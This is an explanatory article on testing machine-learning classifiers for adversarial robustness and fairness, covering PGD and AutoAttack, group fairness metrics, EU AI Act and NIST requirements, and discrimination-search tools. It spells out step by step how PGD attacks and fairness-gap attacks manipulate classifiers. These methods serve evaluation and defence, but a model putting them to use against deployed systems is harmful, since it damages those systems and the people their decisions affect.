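# Testing machine-learning systems for adversarial robustness and fairness together

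## What do robustness tests and fairness tests measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns something, such as a photograph or a loan application, to one of a fixed set of categories. Machine-learning classifiers learn their rules from labelled examples, and people who test them usually start with accuracy, the share of new cases that the classifier gets right. Accuracy does not measure adversarial robustness or fairness. Robustness tests measure how often someone could make the classifier go wrong by deliberately making small changes to its input. Fairness tests measure whether its errors, or its favourable decisions, fall unequally on groups of people, such as women and men.

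Robustness tests and fairness tests developed largely separately, while robustness researchers worked mostly with images and fairness researchers mostly with tables of personal records. Since about 2020, a growing number of papers have combined the two, and some reach opposite conclusions because they use the same names for different quantities.

### Robust error and the distance to the boundary

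A classifier that approves or rejects applications might compute a score $f(x)$ from the input $x$, approving if the score is positive and rejecting if it is negative. The inputs whose score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. If each application consisted of two numbers, such as income and debt, the boundary would be a line or curve on a graph. A photograph contains thousands of numbers, so its boundary is in a space with thousands of dimensions, but the definition is the same. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) defines an input's distance from the boundary as the largest radius within which no change to the input alters the answer.

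A norm measures the size of a change to an input. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the size is the straight-line length of the change. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, it is the largest change to any single number, however many numbers change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, testers usually set the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ at 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so every colour value may shift, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps on its scale. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, also require the changed input to remain valid, which means every colour value must stay within its scale.

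The budget is harder to define for tables of personal data, because a category such as occupation can't be changed by a small percentage. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (Rivas and Frank, 2026) uses Adult Income, a benchmark for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker can alter six numeric columns, including age and weekly working hours, but none of the categorical ones. The largest budget, $\varepsilon = 0.3$, allows a change of up to 0.3 standard deviations in each numeric column, so it isn't comparable to an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 on an image.

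With a budget fixed, robust error is the probability that some allowed change produces a wrong answer. If $X$ is a random input, $Y$ its correct label and $h$ the classifier's answer, then

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\varepsilon) = \Pr\big(\text{there is a } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } h(X+\delta) \ne Y\big).$$

The attacker may also choose to change nothing, so every input that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards robust error. What remains consists of inputs that start out right and lie close enough to the boundary to be pushed over it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, wrote this down as a sum:

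$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Natural error, or clean error, $R_{\text{nat}} = \Pr(h(X) \ne Y)$, is the error rate on unaltered inputs. Boundary error, $R_{\text{bdy}}$, is the probability that an input is classified correctly but some change within the budget would cause an error. Suppose a classifier errs on 10 of 100 inputs, and an attacker could cause errors on 30 of the other 90. Natural error is 10%, boundary error is 30%, and robust error is their sum, 40%, which leaves a robust accuracy of 60%. Without the condition that the input is first classified correctly, a misclassified input near the boundary would be counted twice in robust error.

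Zhang and colleagues also built an extreme example of how natural error and boundary error can differ. Inputs are points on a line, and the correct label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes exactly has a natural error of 0%, but every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that labels everything positive has no decision boundary, so its natural error and robust error are both 50%, and it scores better on robust error. Real data are less extreme, but the example shows why boundary error should be read alongside natural error, since a model can be hard to attack because its output depends little on its input.

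### How the PGD attack works

Nobody can try every change within the budget, so testers search for a bad one. The usual method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and on the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which each input number would have to move to make the loss rise fastest. One step is

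$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y))\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss, $y$ the correct label, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the allowed region. In practice the tester proceeds as follows.

1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original input.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, holding the model fixed.
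3. Move every input number by $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any number that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to the limit, and clip it to the valid range.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps, then restart from another random point and keep the worst result for each input.

Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step of 2 on CIFAR-10, so a colour value of 100 could end up anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient is positive each time, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The method updates all the other values in the image in the same way at the same time. It is called "descent" because it descends on the negative of the loss, which means it climbs the loss. Nine years later, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used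 much the same method, with 20 steps of a quarter of the budget each, random starts and three restarts.

An attack can miss a harmful change that exists, so robust accuracy under any particular attack is an upper bound on the true figure, and the bound can be loose. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Croce and Hein traced worse failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the usual loss function. When a model puts a probability of almost 1 on the right answer, the computed gradient rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing one model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, was enough to make the attack work again. Croce and Hein then built AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with no settings to tune, and ran it on more than 50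 published models. It reduced robust accuracy by more than 10% for 13 of them.

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, lists a CIFAR-10 model that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to the model. Attack settings matter too. Rivas and Frank trained against a nominal budget of 0.3, but as they point out, their training attack took ten steps of 0.01 from the clean input, so it could change each input value by at most 0.10. These problems also affect comparisons between groups. If a model is more confident about one group than another, a weak attack could stall more often on the first group and produce a gap that a stronger attack would shrink or reverse.

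PGD also supplies the main defence. In adversarial training, the developer attacks each batch of training examples with the current model and then updates the model on the attacked versions. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, X+\delta, Y)\Big],$$

with the attacker choosing the change $\delta$ inside the brackets and the developer choosing the model's parameters $\theta$ outside. Variants mix in clean examples. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their formula, has one term for accuracy and another that pushes the boundary away from the data, with a dial between them.

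Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench listed at a budget of 8/255. On average, they scored 87.49% on clean images and 53.44% under AutoAttack, and their clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. One reason to test fairness alongside robustness is to check whether that loss falls evenly on everyone.

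### Group fairness from a table of counts

The most common fairness measures require only counts, not gradients. For example, a bank's model might approve or reject 100 applicants from each of two groups, and the bank might later learn who would have repaid.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, rejected | Would default, approved | Would default, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 54 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
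| Group B | 16 | 4 | 6 | 74 |

Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. The bank approves 58 applicants from group A and 22 from group B, a demographic parity difference of 36 percentage points.

Equal opportunity compares groups using only the people who deserve the favourable decision. Of those who would repay, the bank approves 54 of 60 in group A (90%) and 16 of 20 in group B (80%). These are the true-positive rates, and the gap of 10 percentage points between them is the equal opportunity difference.

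Equalized odds also compares the groups' error rates among people who would default. The bank wrongly approves 4 of 40 such people in group A (10%) and 6 of 80 in group B (7.5%). Equalized odds requires both these false-positive rates and the true-positive rates to match across groups, and here neither pair matches.

Accuracy parity requires equal error rates across groups. The model makes 10 mistakes in each group, so it satisfies accuracy parity exactly, although the same decisions are 36 points off on another fairness measure.

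Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* because they saw two flaws in demographic parity. A lender can satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. A perfect model also violates it whenever the groups differ in the outcome. In the table, a flawless lender would approve 60 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, a difference of 40 points, which is larger than the imperfect model's. That lender would fully satisfy both equalized odds and accuracy parity. Demographic parity therefore needs another justification, such as a belief that the recorded outcomes themselves reflect past discrimination, which counts cannot confirm or refute.

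Rivas and Frank give an identity that connects these quantities. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the shares of each group who would repay, and TPR and FPR the true-positive and false-positive rates. Then the demographic parity difference equals

$$\pi_A(\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B) + (1-\pi_A)(\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B) + (\pi_A - \pi_B)(\text{TPR}_B - \text{FPR}_B).$$

For the table this comes to 6 + 1 + 29 = 36 points. Most of the difference comes from the last term, which reflects the different repayment rates, and little comes from unequal treatment of people with the same outcome. The identity also explains why closing one gap need not close another. Rivas and Frank prove that a demographic parity difference of zero is compatible with any equal opportunity difference, in either direction. When they limited the parity gap during adversarial training of a small neural network, the gap on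 clean data fell from 18.30 to 10.04 points, while the equal opportunity difference went from 8.74 points in favour of men to 8.70 points in favour of women. The sign is worth reporting because an audit that gave only sizes would have shown almost no change in equal opportunity.

A model that gives everyone the same answer can pass some fairness tests, just as it can pass robustness tests. A bank that approves everyone satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, and no attack can change its decisions. But it fails accuracy parity, because 40% of its approvals in group A and 80% in group B would be mistakes.

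Individual fairness, as set out in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), means that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. The difference in two people's chances of an outcome should be no larger than the difference between them. Counts per group cannot verify this, so someone has to decide which applicants are alike for the purpose of lending and then compare the model's decisions on them.

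### Three questions that get confused

A paper on "fairness and robustness" may address any of three questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

One question is whether attack methods can find discrimination. The tester looks for a discriminatory pair, two inputs that differ only in a protected attribute but receive different decisions. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 164 publications, gives the example of a program that rates the emotion in a text and changes its rating when "man" becomes "woman". The search resembles an adversarial attack because both make a small change to the input and check whether the output changes. Unlike an adversarial example, though, a discriminatory pair counts as an error without a correct label, because the difference between the two decisions is itself the finding.

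Some groups may also be easier to attack than others. The bank's model has 90% clean accuracy in both groups. Suppose an attacker can make 30 correct decisions wrong in group A and 50 in group B. Robust accuracy is then 60% in group A and 40% in group B. The table of counts doesn't show this difference. Hardt and colleagues call measures like those above "oblivious" because they depend only on the decisions, the outcomes and the group labels, none of which includes each applicant's distance from the decision boundary.

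Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, proposed measuring, for each group, the share of members whom the model classifies correctly and who lie farther than a distance $\tau$ from its decision boundary. That share is the group's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of $\tau$. They call a difference in this share between groups "robustness bias". In their toy example, a classifier gets every point right, but 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other lie within the attacker's reach. Another boundary separates the same points equally accurately and leaves 30% of each subgroup exposed. The disparity here is a property of the boundary that training happened to produce, and a developer could in principle have chosen another.

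A fairness score can also be tested under attack. Here the attacker tries to widen a gap between groups and need not cause errors in general. Chai and Wang (2023), in *To Be Robust and to Be Fair*, keep the PGD steps but replace the loss with a measure of the gap, so that the attack raises the scores of the advantaged group and lowers those of the disadvantaged one. On CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, an attack with a budget of 0.1 increased the difference in true-positive rates between young and old people from 0.03 to 0.86.

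Equal robust accuracy does not protect against such an attack, as the bank's table can show. Suppose that in each group the attacker can flip 30 correct decisions and no incorrect ones, so that robust accuracy is 60% in both. If the 30 in group A are all rejected applicants, and the 30 in group B include all 16 who were correctly approved, an attacker can raise approvals in group A to 88 and cut those in group B to 6. The parity difference then grows from 36 to 82 points. If instead the 30 in group A are all approved applicants and the 30 in group B are all rejected, the attacker cannot widen the gap, and the difference stays at 36. The two cases have identical clean counts and robust accuracies but differ in which decisions lie near the boundary.

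### Groups of people and classes of things

Much of the literature also uses "fairness" to mean similar performance across output classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, introduced the name "robust fairness" in this sense after finding that an adversarially trained network was far worse on pictures of cats than on pictures of cars. Their criteria require equal clean error and equal robust error in every class. *GF-Score* (2026) lists many follow-up methods with the same aim, and Rivas and Frank note that the groups in this image work are labels, not protected attributes. Uneven performance across classes is a real problem, as in Xu and colleagues' example of a car that reads most traffic signs well and a few of them badly. But it is a different problem from discrimination, and "class-wise disparity" is the clearer name for it.

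Some papers deal with both protected groups and classes, which are sets of examples with the same correct answer. Nanda and colleagues define robustness bias for any division of the data, by race or by label. Tran and colleagues study protected groups, but their proofs assume that the group and the correct answer coincide, to keep the mathematics manageable. The simplification matters because some fairness measures suit protected groups but not classes. Each group of loan applicants includes people who would repay and people who would not, so it makes sense to compare approval rates or true-positive rates between groups. Every picture in the class "cat" has the same correct answer. We can still compare error rates between cats and cars, but demographic parity would require the model to answer "cat" equally often for both.

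## Why are the two assessed together?

Robustness tests, searches for discriminatory pairs and group fairness measures need different data and calculations, so it isn't obvious that one audit should cover all three. Several arguments favor combining them, but some justify less joint testing than their advocates suggest.

### A change that should not matter

An adversarial attack and a search for discriminatory pairs resemble each other because both test a condition of the same form. For each input $x$, the tester defines a set $S(x)$ of variants that ought to receive the same decision, and checks whether

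$$h(x') = h(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

In a robustness test, $S(x)$ contains every input within the perturbation budget. In a search for discriminatory pairs, it contains the same record with a different sex or race. Because both tests have the same form, a tester can often adapt a search method from one to the other.

But the sets may barely overlap. Rivas and Frank's attacker never changes the recorded sex, so a model that approved every man and no woman would never change a decision under that attack. A model that does not use sex has no discriminatory pairs on sex, yet it could reverse many decisions when working hours change by a fraction of a standard deviation.

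Group fairness doesn't fit the form, because it compares different people instead of changing one person's input. Some repairs for group gaps create discriminatory pairs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) uses a notion of fairness that encourages treating people differently so that groups reach comparable outcomes, and one method it lists is to use a model's scores differently for each group. Suppose a bank approves members of group A who score above 50 and members of group B who score above 40. The approval rates may now match, but the bank approves an applicant from group B with a score of 45 and rejects an otherwise identical applicant from group A. The shared form is therefore a reason to combine robustness tests with tests of individual fairness, but an auditor who cares mainly about gaps between groups needs a different reason.

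### Averages and small groups

A single score for a whole test set mostly reflects the largest group in it. Suppose a bank tests two models on 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, and both models classify 90% of each group correctly. Under the same attack, one model has a robust accuracy of 61% in both groups, while the other has 65% in group A and 25% in group B. Over all 1,000 applicants, robust accuracy is 61% for both models. The difference appears only if the bank calculates robust accuracy for each group.

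Cresswell defines accuracy disparity as the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups $a$ and $b$:

$$\Delta_{\text{acc}} = \max_{a,b}\,\big[\text{acc}(\mathcal{D}_a) - \text{acc}(\mathcal{D}_b)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_a$ is the part of the data that belongs to group $a$. A tester can apply the formula to clean data or to attacked data. For the bank's second model it gives 0 points on clean applications and 40 points on attacked ones.

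Fairness scores are averages too, so they can hide failures within a group. If the bank approves 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, it satisfies demographic parity exactly. It may still have approved 45 of the 50 women under 40 and only 5 of the 50 older women.

This argument is hard to dispute because it doesn't depend on evidence about how robustness and fairness affect each other. However, estimates for small groups are imprecise. If 25% of the 100 people in group B keep a correct decision under attack, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way. With 20 people, it would be about 19 points. The maximum in the formula also tends to grow by chance as the number of groups grows, so an auditor who compares 30 small subgroups will probably find a sizeable gap even if the model treats them all alike. Cresswell recommends building shared benchmarks that deliberately include underrepresented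 groups, which would help if those groups were large enough to measure.

### Repairs with side effects

Suppose a company checks a model for bias, approves it, and then has a security team retrain it to resist attacks. The bias results then come from a model the company no longer uses. This matters if the retraining changes the gaps between groups, and there is evidence that it can. Cresswell cites work in which adversarial training widened disparities, and work in which fairness methods moved the decision boundary closer to the training examples, making those examples easier to attack. The cited evidence on adversarial training is largely about gaps between output classes, so it doesn't by itself show harm to protected groups.

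Cresswell argues more broadly that such side effects are common. The survey covers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability (whether people can understand why a model made a decision) and uncertainty quantification (measuring how uncertain a model's predictions are). For each of the ten pairs of properties, Cresswell looked for harm in both directions and gave examples in all twenty cases.

For example, one privacy method limits how much any one person's record can influence a model. During training, each record produces a gradient, which pushes the model towards a better answer for that record. The method shrinks every gradient longer than a fixed limit and then adds random noise. Suppose the limit is 1, a typical record from the majority has a gradient of length 0.5, and a record from a small group that the model handles badly has a gradient of length 4. The method shrinks the second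 gradient to 1, so that record has twice the influence of the first instead of eight times. The model therefore learns less from the people it serves worst. Cresswell identifies this uneven shrinking as the main reason that private training widens accuracy gaps between groups.

Repeating the old tests after a repair might not be enough. For example, some fairness methods make a model behave more similarly across groups. This protects against the standard membership inference attack, in which the attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in the training data. But the same methods make the model more vulnerable to a version that takes group membership into account. A company that repeated only the standard attack would conclude that privacy had improved. The same problem arises with fairness under attack, since a PGD test and a fairness test on clean data can both miss an attack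 that Chai and Wang's method would find.

The survey is weaker evidence for how often repairs cause harm. Cresswell considered only one or a few technical methods for each property and reasoned that harm must be common if it still turns up in every combination. But this doesn't limit the choice of experiments, and one published example per direction shows only that harm can happen. Cresswell also looked only for harm, while acknowledging that some interactions are beneficial. Some of the twenty cases are also weaker than others. For example, the argument that explanations harm uncertainty estimates rests partly on the fact that explanations are themselves uncertain, which is hardly a side effect on the model's own estimates.

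Cresswell suggests that practitioners rank the relevant properties before development, choose a metric for each, and measure all of them again after every change, with automated tests where possible. Some harm may be acceptable if it is small and the benefit is large. Two separate teams could do most of this, as long as both test the final version of the model and someone designs tests for attacks that target the gap.

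### What laws and frameworks require

Laws and official frameworks increasingly name both properties, so the same organisation often has to test for both, though not necessarily jointly.

The EU AI Act imposes its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include software that judges creditworthiness or decides on university admissions. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against any they find. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. However, Article 10 sets no limit on the gap between groups in the finished model's decisions.

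Adversarial examples come under a different provision. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems need an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their measures against attacks must, where appropriate, cover inputs designed to make the model err. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that the legal term "robustness" covers accidental faults, while resistance to deliberate attacks belongs under "cybersecurity". Adversarial robustness, as machine-learning researchers use the term, is therefore mostly a cybersecurity duty in the Act.

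Article 15 does address bias in feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after release, its developer must reduce the risk that biased outputs will shape its future inputs. For example, a lender finds out whether applicants repay only if it approves them, so a model that wrongly rejects one group may never receive the data that would correct it. Nolte and colleagues note that fairness researchers study this problem more often than robustness researchers do.

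Nolte and colleagues also point out that, under an annex to the Act, accuracy should be measured both overall and for the specific groups on whom the system will be used. Neither article requires developers to measure accuracy by group under attack, so a developer could report both figures and separately test the system against adversarial examples without calculating it.

The Act comes closest to a joint assessment in its rules on risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9* page requires that measures against risks give "due consideration" to how the requirements for high-risk systems interact when applied together. Since those requirements include Articles 10 and 15, a developer who ignored the effect of adversarial training on group gaps would have difficulty showing compliance. Developers must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds that they set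 in advance. These metrics could include robust accuracy by group, but the Act does not require it.

None of these high-risk requirements applies as of December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July to postpone them because, according to its preamble, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were delayed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

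The amendment also affects who can carry out a fairness test. To compare groups, a tester needs to know who belongs to each, but European data protection law restricts the use of information such as ethnicity. The Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias. The amendment moved that permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to other developers and to organisations that use AI systems. The preamble ties the permission to bias, so a security team splitting its attack results by ethnicity would presumably have to justify the work as a bias test.

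Technical standards will determine much of what developers do in practice, and at least one draft treated robustness and fairness separately. Davenport's *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* outlines the June 2025 draft of a European standard on data. The draft had neighbouring clauses on removing bias and on poisoned data, which is training data that an attacker has tampered with. The poisoning clause referred readers to cybersecurity, and the bias clause referred them to bias.

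*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists security and fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. It states that addressing the characteristics one at a time won't make a system trustworthy, and gives a highly secure but unfair system as an example of an undesirable result. Yet the framework's list of measurements puts security and resilience in item 2.7 and fairness and bias in item 2.11, and neither item calls for results on the other. The measurements are supposed to inform decisions about trade-offs, which the framework leaves to the organisation.

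The fairness part of that framework may change. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress and that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, among other subjects. The notice doesn't mention bias or fairness, so it is unclear how much of item 2.11 will remain.

Singapore's AI Verify goes further by testing both properties with one piece of software. The AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* describes fairness tests that compare eight rates between groups, including true-positive and false-positive rates. For robustness on tabular data, the toolkit alters the test set with a boundary attack, which needs only the model's decisions, not its gradients. It then compares the model's accuracy on the original and altered data. For images, it applies corruptions such as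 blur, which don't involve an attacker.

A company can put all these results in one report, but the fairness and robustness metrics remain separate. The listed robustness metrics are overall accuracies, so the two bank models with 61% robust accuracy would look the same. The software already produces the altered data needed for a joint test, which a user could run by splitting the accuracy on that data by group. However, the AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* documentation describes the attack plugin as designed mainly for images and advises caution with tabular results, and data from loan and job applications is usually tabular.

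### The case for separate assessment

Robustness tests, unlike most fairness tests, measure how a model performs under attack. A lender that approves 90% of creditworthy applicants in one group and 80% in another regularly turns away deserving people, even if nobody attacks its model. A robust accuracy of 60% harms nobody until someone exploits the weakness, so its importance depends on who might attack and why. Robust error also counts changes in both directions, although loan applicants have a reason only to turn rejections into approvals. If one group's applications are easier to push across the decision boundary, some of its members may find it easier to get loans by misreporting their circumstances, which is a different kind of inequality from wrongful refusals.

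This is a good reason to weigh the results differently, but a weaker reason to measure them separately. Cresswell notes that researchers often test with an attacker because they want stable performance in unforeseen conditions, so an attacker can be used to search for failures even when nobody expects an attack.

The legal duties differ too. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidental faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because developers have more control over faults than over attackers. Developers can also show compliance with the cybersecurity requirement through a certificate under another EU law, the Cybersecurity Act, to the extent that the certificate covers it. The remedies also differ, since a company might respond to bias by collecting better data and to an attack by detecting and blocking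 it. So it makes sense for different specialists to be responsible for each and to keep separate records for regulators. But if security is certified separately, a change in the gaps between groups can go unnoticed unless someone repeats the fairness tests on the certified version.

Joint testing carries a privacy risk that its supporters tend to overlook. Cresswell observes that collecting and storing group labels exposes people to leaks and hacks. An audit that splits every attack result by ethnicity or disability gives more testers access to those labels. The risk is lower if the security team gives its results for each record to a smaller group that has access to the labels and does the comparison.

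Finally, combining the two results into one score can mislead. If an auditor averages robust accuracy with 100 minus the demographic parity difference, a model with 60% robust accuracy and a 20-point gap scores 70. So does a model with 90% robust accuracy and a 50-point gap, although a regulator concerned about discrimination would treat them very differently. The auditor could instead use the lower of the two numbers, in line with NIST's view that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This gives 60 for the first model and 50 for the second, but the ranking depends on the choice of fairness measure and perturbation budget. Nolte and colleagues mention research on "fairness hacking", in which developers choose the metrics that make their model look best, and a combined score gives them more settings to choose from. An auditor can avoid this by testing the same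 model for both properties and publishing the results separately for each group.

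## How does a search for adversarial inputs find discrimination?

Before a tester can adapt an adversarial attack to search for discrimination, someone has to decide which differences between people should not affect the model's output. That is harder than deciding how much noise an attack may add to a photograph.

### Individual fairness as a robustness condition

Dwork and colleagues, in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wrote individual fairness as an inequality. Their classifier $M$ gives each person a set of chances, such as a 90% chance of approval and a 10% chance of rejection. It is fair if, for every two people $x$ and $y$,

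$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x, y).$$

Here $d$ measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, from 0 if they are alike to 1 if they have nothing relevant in common. $D$ measures how different their chances are. For a yes-or-no decision, one natural choice of $D$ is the gap between the two approval probabilities. If one applicant has a 90% chance of a loan and another has a 60% chance, $D$ is 0.3, so the lender is fair to them only if $d$ is at least 0.3. Mathematicians call this requirement a Lipschitz condition, which means that the output can't change faster than the input.

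The Lipschitz condition covers every pair of people at every distance, so it is much stricter than a robustness test with a single budget. It is especially hard to meet with firm decisions. When a lender approves one person and rejects another, $D$ is 1, so the two must count as completely unlike, even if they are just either side of the threshold. This is why the classifier assigns probabilities to outcomes. A lender could comply by using a lottery near the threshold, with the chance of approval rising gradually as applicants' finances improve, though rejected applicants might not find this fairer.

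A lender that gives every applicant the same chance of approval satisfies the condition. Dwork and colleagues therefore let the lender choose, among the classifiers that comply, the one that minimizes its loss. The condition also doesn't guarantee demographic parity. If the members of two groups are far apart on average according to $d$, their approval rates can differ widely without violating the condition.

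### Who chooses the distance?

A lender that chose its own distance $d$ could pass by declaring any two people it treats differently to be unlike. Dwork and colleagues distrust the company that makes the decisions. They expect a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose one, with the distance public and open to revision. They concede that obtaining such a distance is "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework.

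For example, two loan applicants might have the same salary, but one took three years off to raise children. Someone who thinks years of experience predict repayment will place them some way apart, while someone who thinks the gap mostly reflects the applicant's sex will place them close together. The formula doesn't determine who is right, because they disagree about what $d$ should be. Colleges face a similar problem: Dwork and colleagues note that some admissions offices add points to the test scores of disadvantaged students.

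Critics have mostly accepted the principle but attacked its feasibility. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) points out that people who are alike for one purpose may not be alike for another, so policymakers would need a new distance measure for each use. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) supports having outsiders impose the measure but questions how anyone would come up with it, and mentions a proposal to rely on a human arbiter's judgements. But an arbiter can judge only some of the pairs. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), the right measure will often not be a simple function of the features the model sees, and no method that works from a sample of judgements can guarantee that the condition holds for every pair.

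Most testing tools avoid the dispute by using a crude distance. They set the distance to 0 for two records that differ only in protected attributes and place no limit on any other pair. The condition then requires only that there be no discriminatory pairs. *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), treats this as a special case of Dwork and colleagues' definition and calls it causal fairness. Nobody has to decide how alike two different people are, but the test doesn't cover the applicant with the career break unless another record differs from hers only in protected attributes.

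### Why random guessing is slow

Suppose a lender computes the score $x + 0.4s$, where $x$ summarises an applicant's finances and $s$ is 1 for men and 0 for women, and approves when the score is at least 0. Women need $x \ge 0$ and men need $x \ge -0.4$, so decisions differ by sex only when $-0.4 \le x < 0$.

A tester who draws $x$ at random between −10 and 10 hits that window 2% of the time, because the window is 0.4 wide and the range is 20 wide. The tester needs 50 draws on average to find a pair. If the lender's weight on sex were 0.004 instead of 0.4, the tester would need about 5,000.

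A tester who can see the gradient needs far fewer steps. Suppose the search starts at $x = 7.3$, where the score is 7.3 for a woman and 7.7 for a man. The tester knows from the gradient that the score falls by 1 for each unit that $x$ falls, so lowering $x$ by 7.5 changes the scores to −0.2 and 0.2. This finds a discriminatory pair in one step, and the search would still take one step if the weight on sex were smaller.

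Real models aren't linear, so a search usually needs several steps, and the step size matters. Starting from 7.3, a search that lowered $x$ by 1 each time would reach 0.3 and then −0.7, skipping the window. This wouldn't affect an ordinary adversarial attack, which only needs to cross the boundary, but a search for discrimination has to stop in the narrow region between the boundary for men and the boundary for women.

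### Random sampling and local search

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, presented the first of the well-known tools, Themis. The tester supplies a list of the attributes and their possible values. Themis generates a random record, runs the model on it, and then runs it again with every other combination of the protected values. If any of these changes the decision, the record counts as discriminatory. The share of such records is the model's causal discrimination score. Themis keeps sampling until its margin of error,

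$$z^* \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}},$$

falls below a limit that the tester sets, where $p$ is the share found so far, $r$ is the number of records tried and $z^*$ is a constant that depends on the desired confidence.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 models that predict income or credit risk, 12 of which came from research on avoiding discrimination. One decision tree, trained not to discriminate by gender, gave men and women favourable decisions at rates only 0.52 points apart. Yet changing the recorded gender reversed the decision for 11.27% of inputs. The model favoured men for some inputs and women for others, so the differences nearly cancelled out. Changing the recorded race reversed 38.40% of its decisions.

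When Galhotra and colleagues searched for every combination of attributes on which a model discriminated, they used 99% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points. That margin is adequate for a score of 38% but not for a small one. For the lender above, about 52 records would satisfy the formula, and a tester would learn only that the score was 2%, give or take 5 points. There is also roughly a one-in-three chance that none of the 52 records would be discriminatory. In that case $p$ is 0, the formula gives a margin of 0, and Themis stops as soon as it reaches its minimum sample.

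*Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) introduced Aequitas, which adds a second phase to the random sampling that Themis uses. The first, global phase samples inputs at random. The second, local phase takes each discriminatory input found so far and changes one ordinary attribute by one unit, up or down, to see whether the new input is also discriminatory. The simplest version picks the attribute and direction at random. More elaborate versions track which attributes and directions have worked and choose those more often.

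The local phase of Aequitas relies on the model being robust to small changes in attributes other than the protected one, such as sex. If those changes rarely alter the output, then the neighbours of a discriminatory input will probably get the same outputs as it does for both values of the protected attribute, and so be discriminatory too. Udeshi and colleagues tested six classifiers, and in the best case 70% of the inputs that Aequitas generated were discriminatory.

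*Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (2018) introduced a tool that later papers call SG, for symbolic generation. SG approximates the model around an input with a small decision tree, takes the conditions along one branch (for example, "income above 40 and age below 30"), reverses one of them, and uses a constraint solver to find an input that meets the new conditions. In the paper's experiments on four benchmarks, the share of successful tests fell from 43.9% to 25.2% when the directed part of the search was switched off.

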